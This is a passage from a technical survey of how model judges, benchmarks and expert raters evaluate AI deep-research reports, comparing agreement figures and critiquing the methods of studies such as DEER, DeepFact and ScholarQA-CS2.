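DREAM differs from RACE and FACT in its criteria, tools and formulas, so these experiments can't show how much each difference matters. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) isolated the effect of letting the judge see the source document. The same model judged the same texts with and without the source, using the same instructions and scoring.

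One test used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection in which people labelled whether a document supports each claim. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 0.5. A second test used RAGTruth, in which annotators marked the errors in answers that models wrote from retrieved passages. The table gives the range across three judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Measure | Without the source | With the source |
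|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact, balanced accuracy | 0.565 to 0.587 | 0.775 to 0.795 |
| RAGTruth, F1 for finding errors | 0.185 to 0.217 | 0.336 to 0.476 |
| RAGTruth, share of error-free answers' text flagged | 73% to 80% | 25% to 57% |

A weaker judge with the source outperformed a stronger one without it. On RAGTruth, Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable of the three judges, had an F1 of 0.217 without the source, while a mid-tier judge with the source reached 0.336. On LLM-AggreFact, the best result without the source was also far below the worst result with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Judges without the source also flagged most of the text in answers that contained no errors (last row).

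In one RAGTruth example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system answered that the passages it had retrieved did not allow an estimate. This answer looked cautious, and the judge found no errors in three separate runs without the passages. When given the passages, it flagged the error, citing a range of $100 to $300 per square foot in the first one.

These were mostly short texts, and the benefit can shrink with longer ones. For one set of summaries, giving the judge the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. In the question-answering part of RAGTruth, a judge given only the three source sentences closest to each claim still caught 98% of the errors it had found with the full source, with slightly more false alarms. A deep-research report may draw on dozens of long pages, so selecting passages well could matter as much as having the pages.

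RACE gives its judge a second report instead of sources, and another test by Kumar and colleagues suggests that this is a poor way to find errors. On news summaries, their judge's balanced accuracy was 0.565 with the summary alone, 0.552 with a human-written reference summary added, and 0.769 with the original article added instead. With both the article and the reference, it fell to 0.618 because the judge wrongly flagged more correct sentences. The researchers think the judge treated facts missing from the reference as unsupported. A reference helped on questions with a single correct answer.

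Yet Du and colleagues found that removing the comparison report lowered RACE's agreement with experts from 71% to 67%. The two findings are compatible, since a second report may help a judge rank reports the way readers would, but not help it find false statements.

### DEER: checking sentences without a citation

Reports often cite a source once and rely on it for several sentences. FACT would check only the sentence with the citation. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, try to recover the source for the others too. Their example has four sentences about solar cells:

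1. Cells with several layers have reached efficiencies above 45% in laboratories. This sentence has a citation.
2. The increase is due to the layering of different materials.
3. In the next paragraph, the higher efficiency will reduce the land that solar farms need.
4. The new panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane.

A model looks for any earlier sentences that each uncited sentence depends on. It links the second and third sentences to the first, so they inherit its citation, and the software checks all three against the cited page. It finds no source for the hurricane claim and leaves that claim unchecked.

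This covers much more of a report, including sentences in which the system draws conclusions from a source. But the evidence still comes from the report's own sources, so a false claim that matches its source also passes here. The hurricane claim, which most needs checking, never reaches the fact-checking step.

Links between sentences can also be wrong. Han and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because an inherited page counts only if it supports the claim. That rule keeps a false claim from passing because of a wrong link, but a true claim linked to the wrong page will still fail. A reasonable inference, such as the one about land, may also fail if the page covers only laboratory results.

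In tests against expert labels, the models in DEER's chosen setup found about 91% of the claims. They separated claims the software could check from those it couldn't with an F1 of 79, and judged whether claims were supported with an F1 of 87. Each step works fairly well, but errors can accumulate across the three steps.

DEER also has a model judge grade each report on 101 rubric items, using expert guidance about what a good answer should contain. This guidance brought the judges' ratings closer to those of experts. The table compares one of the judge's scores with information integrity, which comes from the claim checks, both out of 10.

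| System | Analytical soundness | Information integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 5.70 | 2.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 5.14 | 6.92 |
| GPT-5.2, no search | 6.21 | 2.11 |
| GPT-5.2, with search | 6.05 | 5.57 |

A team that considered only the judge's analysis score would turn search off. Han and colleagues suggest that using many outside sources can make a report's argument less clear.

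### When the search fails or the experts are wrong

Checkers that search the web for every claim make many mistakes on research reports. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested several on 621 claims from 15 reports. The paper's own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, summarises the documents it finds, and generates follow-up questions about details that the summaries omit. All the checkers in the table used GPT-4.1.

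| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims approved | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | $1.16 |

SAFE and VeriScore rejected most of the supported claims. They judge from short search extracts and often default to "unsupported" when the search finds nothing useful. The researchers also adapted GPT-Researcher, a deep-research system, for checking. Its precision and recall imply that it approved more than three quarters of the *unsupported* claims, often because a source was on roughly the right topic. The same figures imply that about 61% of the test claims were supported, so approving everything would have beaten SAFE.

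DeepFact-Eval costs $1.16 a claim, or $116 for 100 claims. Checking ten at a time cuts the total to $21 but lowers accuracy by seven points. RACE costs about $0.13 a report, and DEER costs $0.50 to $1.00. A team could save money by reserving the expensive check for the claims that matter most, such as a death toll.

Human judgments are also an unreliable standard for these claims. Huang and colleagues asked specialists to check claims in reports from their own fields, including 143 hidden test claims with known answers. Of these, 120 contained planted errors. Without an AI checker, the specialists judged 60.8% of the 143 correctly. They missed at least 33 planted errors, even assuming they misjudged all 23 correct claims.

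The specialists then reviewed the verdicts and evidence of three AI checkers in turn, and changed a label when the checker's evidence was better. After three rounds, their accuracy on the hidden claims was 90.9%. Each label now comes with a written reason, and later evidence can overturn the label. Revisable labels suit disputed and changing facts better than a fixed answer key, although someone still has to decide whose evidence is stronger.

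The procedure also makes DeepFact-Eval's 83.4% harder to interpret, because two of the three checkers were versions of DeepFact-Eval and the specialists had revised the labels after reading its arguments. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark can drift towards the tendencies of the checkers that help build it. Reassuringly, DeepFact-Eval agreed with the original labels 82% and 85% of the time on two older datasets that it had not helped to label.

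A related worry is that the judge is often similar to the model that wrote the report. Gemini judged DeepResearch Bench, and Gemini Deep Research came first. DREAM used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a system running on Claude Opus 4.6 led on factuality, writing, coverage and reasoning. GPT-5.2 graded the writing and analysis for DEER, and GPT-5.2 with search had the highest overall average. These were all strong models, so their reports may have been the best. When Ben Avraham and colleagues reran DREAM with DeepSeek and Kimi models as evaluators, the three systems ranked in the same order on every measure except writing quality.

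Switching to a judge from another company is a good way to check whether the first judge favors one company's style. It is less useful for finding shared mistakes, because the new judge may search the same web, find the same page about engine oil and accept the same outdated rule.

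## ScholarQA-CS2: model judges compared with experts

Comparing two model judges does not show whether either grades reports as an expert would. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI compared a model judge with human experts on ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of 200 computer science questions from real users. The institute built both the benchmark and two of the systems compared, which is another reason to want an outside standard.

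The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives each report four scores:

- **Answer recall** is the share of necessary points that the report covers.
- **Answer relevance** is the share of paragraphs that directly address the question. The researchers added it because deep-research systems strayed off topic more often than they invented facts.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that fully or partly support their claims.
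- **Citation recall** is the share of claims that their citations fully support.

The overall score is the average of the four scores, so careful citations can make up for many missing necessary points. The judge checks citations against excerpts from the sources, and none of the scores measures whether a claim is true.

Another model, Claude Opus 4, compiles each list of necessary points by pooling candidates from several reports. On 25 questions, experts compared these pooled lists with lists that a model wrote from its own knowledge and lists written by humans. The pooled lists won 70% of their comparisons, the model's lists 40%, and the human-written lists 28%. The experts had just read reports on the same questions, which may have favoured lists drawn from reports.

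### Three reports at a time

The researchers hired five experts through the freelance site Upwork, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. Four specialised in computer science and one in mathematics. For each question, an expert read three reports and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals by personal preference, with ties allowed. Each question took 45 to 50 minutes. The reports came from six systems: the institute's ScholarQA, a smaller model trained on ScholarQA's answers, OpenAI Deep Research, STORM, Elicit and Perplexity.

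Two experts ranked each of the 200 sets, which took more than 300 hours of reading and cost about $10,000 at the average pay of $31 an hour. Each ranking of three reports gives three pairs, and the two experts agreed on 55% of the 600 pairs, counting it as a disagreement when one expert called a tie and the other preferred a report. The paper says that agreement rises to 82.9% if such cases get half credit, but that can't be right, because even giving half credit to every disagreement would only raise agreement to 77.5%. If the 82.9% gives these cases full credit instead, the experts picked opposite winners on about 17% of pairs, and in most of their disagreements one expert called a tie.

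The table compares the judge's overall score with the experts' preferences.

| Measure | All data | Where the experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| System level, Kendall's τ | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Report level, Kendall's τ | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Pairs with the same verdict | 51.6% | 62.4% |

Hwang and colleagues point out that 51.6% is close to the experts' 55%. The last column is less reassuring, because the judge's verdict differed from the experts' on 38% of the pairs where two experts agreed.

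### What averaging can and can't fix

A model judge can rank systems correctly while grading individual reports badly. Suppose experts and the judge each grade, on a scale from 1 to 10, the reports that systems A and B wrote on four questions.

| Question | Experts: A | Experts: B | Judge: A | Judge: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
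| Average | 7.0 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 6.5 |

The judge prefers the same report as the experts only on question 4, but its averages, like the experts', put A one point ahead. Its errors on single reports range from −2 to +3 but average +0.5 for both systems, so they don't change the gap between the systems' averages. Random errors shrink with the square root of the number of reports, so a typical error of 2 points on one report becomes 0.2 points in an average over 100.

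*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to grade reports from 0 to 4 on five aspects of quality. GPT-4o's grades differed from the experts' average by a mean of 0.72 points. The four commercial systems tested scored between 2.93 and 3.54 on overall quality, so the judge's typical error on one report was larger than the 0.61-point gap between the best system and the worst. Averages over 100 reports could still tell the systems apart.

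Averaging doesn't remove a bias for or against one system. The ScholarQA-CS2 judge ranked Elicit second of six systems, while the experts ranked it fifth. The judge and the experts disagreed on the order of four of the 15 pairs of systems, and three of those pairs included Elicit. (Four reversals would give a τ of 0.47, slightly higher than the reported 0.40, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) A random ranking would produce four or fewer reversals about one time in seven, so this is modest evidence that the judge can rank systems.

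Without Elicit, τ rises to 0.70, and to 1.00 where the experts agreed. The researchers had put all the reports into one format so that style would not sway the experts, and they suspect that this made Elicit's reports look worse. If so, the formatting caused part of the disagreement. But removing the system with the most disagreement nearly always raises a correlation, so the 1.00 is weak evidence of agreement.

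Changing the judge model made little difference to agreement with the experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 matched the experts on 51.5% to 57.1% of pairs. These are 2025 models, and the results don't show how newer ones would do.

### Testing each score against the right question

Overall preferences don't show which qualities led to them, so in a second experiment the experts also rated each report on the benchmark's criteria before ranking the three. This took about 90 minutes.

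They did this on two sets of questions. Four of the experts first chose benchmark questions in or near their field (20 questions, 60 pairs). All five then wrote questions on topics they knew in depth, ideally from their own research (25 questions, 75 pairs). The table shows how often each of the judge's scores agreed with the experts' preference and with their rating on the same criterion.

| Judge's score | Near their field: preference | Near their field: same criterion | Own topic: preference | Own topic: same criterion |
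|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Overall score | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

Answer recall's agreement with the experts more than doubled when they were asked about recall rather than their preferences. A developer who tested the metric only against preferences would have discarded it.

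The citation scores improved less, partly because the experts and the judge checked different claims. Each expert picked five to eight important claims per report. In a follow-up, 15 researchers in AI and language technology checked 80 claims that the judge had also assessed. They agreed with the judge on 69% of decisions about whether a claim was fully supported (citation recall) and 75% about whether a citation supported its claim (citation precision). Excluding claims from Elicit, which often confused the researchers, agreement rose to 75% and 81%.

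In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the judge was more lenient, accepting a claim that a researcher had rejected. These cases made up about 26% of all the claims, and the judge made the opposite error on about 5%. Across all the claims, its citation recall would therefore be about 22 points higher than the researchers'.

### Does deeper expertise change the verdict?

When experts judged reports on their own topics, their preferences matched the model judge's overall score on 57.3% of pairs, down from 65.0%. Agreement on citation recall also fell, while agreement on relevance rose. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the model judge's assessments are closer to a general researcher's than a specialist's.

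That may be true, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. Overall agreement fell from 39 of 60 pairs to 43 of 75, which could easily be chance. Expertise also wasn't the only change, since the questions were different, a fifth expert joined, and another system, Falcon, replaced Elicit.

In a smaller but more informative test of relevance, the experts reviewed 151 passages on which they and the judge had disagreed, and could read any reasons the judge had given. They insisted on their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time. They more often switched to the judge's answer on questions near their field, and more often called the difference subjective on their own topics. Specialists were apparently harder to persuade, but the others weren't necessarily right to switch.

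The experts also valued different things in a report. One expert's preferences most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and recall, while another's most closely followed their ratings of citation recall and relevance. No single average of the four scores could match both experts' preferences.

### Why other benchmarks report higher agreement

Three other benchmarks for deep-research reports give much higher figures. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs 101 research requests with 2,593 human-written criteria. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method for each aspect of a report, including checklists and error counts. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) derives 44,102 criteria from links between Wikipedia articles. Macro-F1 in the table is the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict.

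| Benchmark | What people judged | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | Which of two reports is better | Same verdict | 51.6% |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | Whether a claim is fully supported | Same verdict | 69% |
| ResearchRubrics | Whether a report meets a criterion | Macro-F1 | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| DRBench Pro | Whether a report covers a given link | Macro-F1 | 0.89 |
| DRBench Pro | Overall quality, from 1 to 10 | Kendall's τ | 0.75 |
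| LiveResearchBench | Which judge's verdict on a checklist item they preferred | Either of two judges | 98.3% and 100% |
| LiveResearchBench | Whether a problem flagged by the judges is real | Share confirmed | 82% and 85.9% |

The choice of systems alone can produce differences this large. Hwang and colleagues found that the judge agreed with the experts on 43.4% of pairs when comparing the two systems the experts had ranked highest, and on 83.7% when comparing the systems ranked first and last. The experts' agreement with one another also rose, from 55.3% to 73.1%. The same judge can therefore seem much better or worse depending on how different the reports are.

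The unit of judgment also matters. In DRBench Pro, annotators decide whether a report covers a particular link, such as the one between the game *Rogue* and permanent death in a case about the history of computer games. This requires careful reading but no knowledge of the subject. Pairs of annotators agreed on such verdicts with a kappa of 0.84 before settling their differences. People are far more consistent at this than at choosing the better of two long reports, so a model judge has a clearer standard to match.

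The LiveResearchBench figures measure something even easier to achieve. For the checklists, a human expert first answered alone, then read the verdicts and reasons of three model judges and said which they preferred. The 98.3% and 100% are the shares of cases in which the expert's choice included Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5. Each item has a yes-or-no answer, so whenever those two judges disagree, one of them must match the expert. On presentation, they disagreed 16.4% of the time. The expert's choice included Gemini in 95% of presentation cases and GPT-5 in 85%. These shares are still high, but the expert had read the judges' reasons before choosing.

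For contradictions and missing citations, the expert checked only problems the judges had reported, 128 of each kind. The 82% and 85.9% are therefore a form of precision, which doesn't account for any problems the judges missed.

The 61.11% ranking agreement that Fan and colleagues report is also hard to interpret. They describe it as the rate of exact matches between human and model rankings of three reports on each of 120 queries. No whole number of rankings out of 120 gives 61.11%, but 220 out of 360 does, so the figure probably counts individual places in the rankings or pairs of reports. Random guessing would get about a third of the places right, or half of the pairs. The researchers had also adjusted the judge's prompts using the same 120 queries, though with different reports.

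DRBench Pro's τ of 0.75 for overall quality is the hardest result to explain away, because it is a report-level figure like ScholarQA-CS2's 0.25. Without ties, 0.75 would mean ordering about 88% of pairs correctly. The six systems in this test were not obviously easier to separate, since their average scores on the benchmark were all between 44.8 and 47.8 out of 100.

However, the human standard was better because Huang and colleagues averaged the grades of three annotators, which removes some of the noise in any one person's opinion. The annotators also graded breadth and depth, the two qualities the metric combines, which may have shaped their grades for overall quality. The ScholarQA-CS2 experts could prefer a report for any reason. Length may also have helped the metric, because the six systems' reports averaged from about 1,500 to 9,000 words, and the researchers did not test a rule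 that picks the longer report. The result is promising but needs repeating, since the study covered 72 reports on only 12 questions.

### The case for specific criteria

Wang and colleagues also asked judges for a single grade on a fixed scale. Even with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 as judges, agreement with people was below 60%. The judges tended to form a good general impression and then stop checking for faults. Narrow questions make this less likely, and an evaluator can audit each answer separately.

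Criteria in ResearchRubrics carry weights from −5 to 5, with negative weights for faults:

score = sum of (weight × verdict) ÷ sum of the positive weights

The verdict is 1 if the report meets the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. For a request about whether social media has been good for society, the criteria include naming at least five areas of society (+5), mentioning a law or policy response (+3), and making sweeping claims about mental health without citations (−4). A report that names five areas, mentions no law or policy response, and partly commits the fault scores (5 − 2) ÷ 8 on these three, or 0.38. Anyone who doubts the score can count the areas, look for the citations, and recalculate it if a verdict is wrong. Since the ScholarQA-CS2 judge erred mostly by being lenient, a reviewer with little time should start with the criteria that a report passed.

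Partial credit is less reliable. When Sharma and colleagues kept all three verdicts, Macro-F1 fell to between 0.53 and 0.57, though some of that drop is expected because three options are harder to match by chance than two. Counting "partly" as "no" also raises the score in the example to 5/8, or 0.63, because the half-committed fault is no longer penalized.

Separate scores also show differences that an average hides. On LiveResearchBench, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research and Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 62.9 and 62.3. The OpenAI system scored 85.0 for coverage and 30.9 for attaching citations to its claims, while Claude scored 49.2 and 50.8. On these scores, the OpenAI system is the better choice for a user who needs a broad first survey, and Claude is better for one who needs traceable claims.

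In ResearchRubrics, adding short examples to the criteria raised Macro-F1 by one to three points, but having a model rewrite and expand them lowered it from between 0.72 and 0.76 to between 0.51 and 0.56. Sharma and colleagues think the rewriting changed the meaning, and take the result as evidence that experts should write the criteria. The ScholarQA-CS2 experts, however, preferred pooled lists compiled by a model to human-written ones, so the quality of criteria may depend more on whether someone checks them than on who writes them.

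A judge can give accurate verdicts on poorly chosen criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 built DRBench Pro's criteria, and Claude Opus 5 ranked first on the benchmark. When Huang and colleagues rebuilt ten cases with another company's model, Claude Opus 5 still led, but its margin over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6.

The way an evaluator combines the verdicts also affects how closely the scores match human grades. DRBench Pro arranges its criteria as a tree, with ten main topics that branch into finer details, and about 80% of the criteria are at the finest level. The unweighted share of criteria met had a τ of only 0.51 with the annotators' overall grades. The τ was 0.75 for a formula that used the same verdicts but gave the main topics equal weight for breadth and rewarded following a chain of related facts for depth.

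Like the slots for situation reports, most criteria of this kind test whether a report contains particular information, not whether that information is true, unless the criterion states the correct answer.
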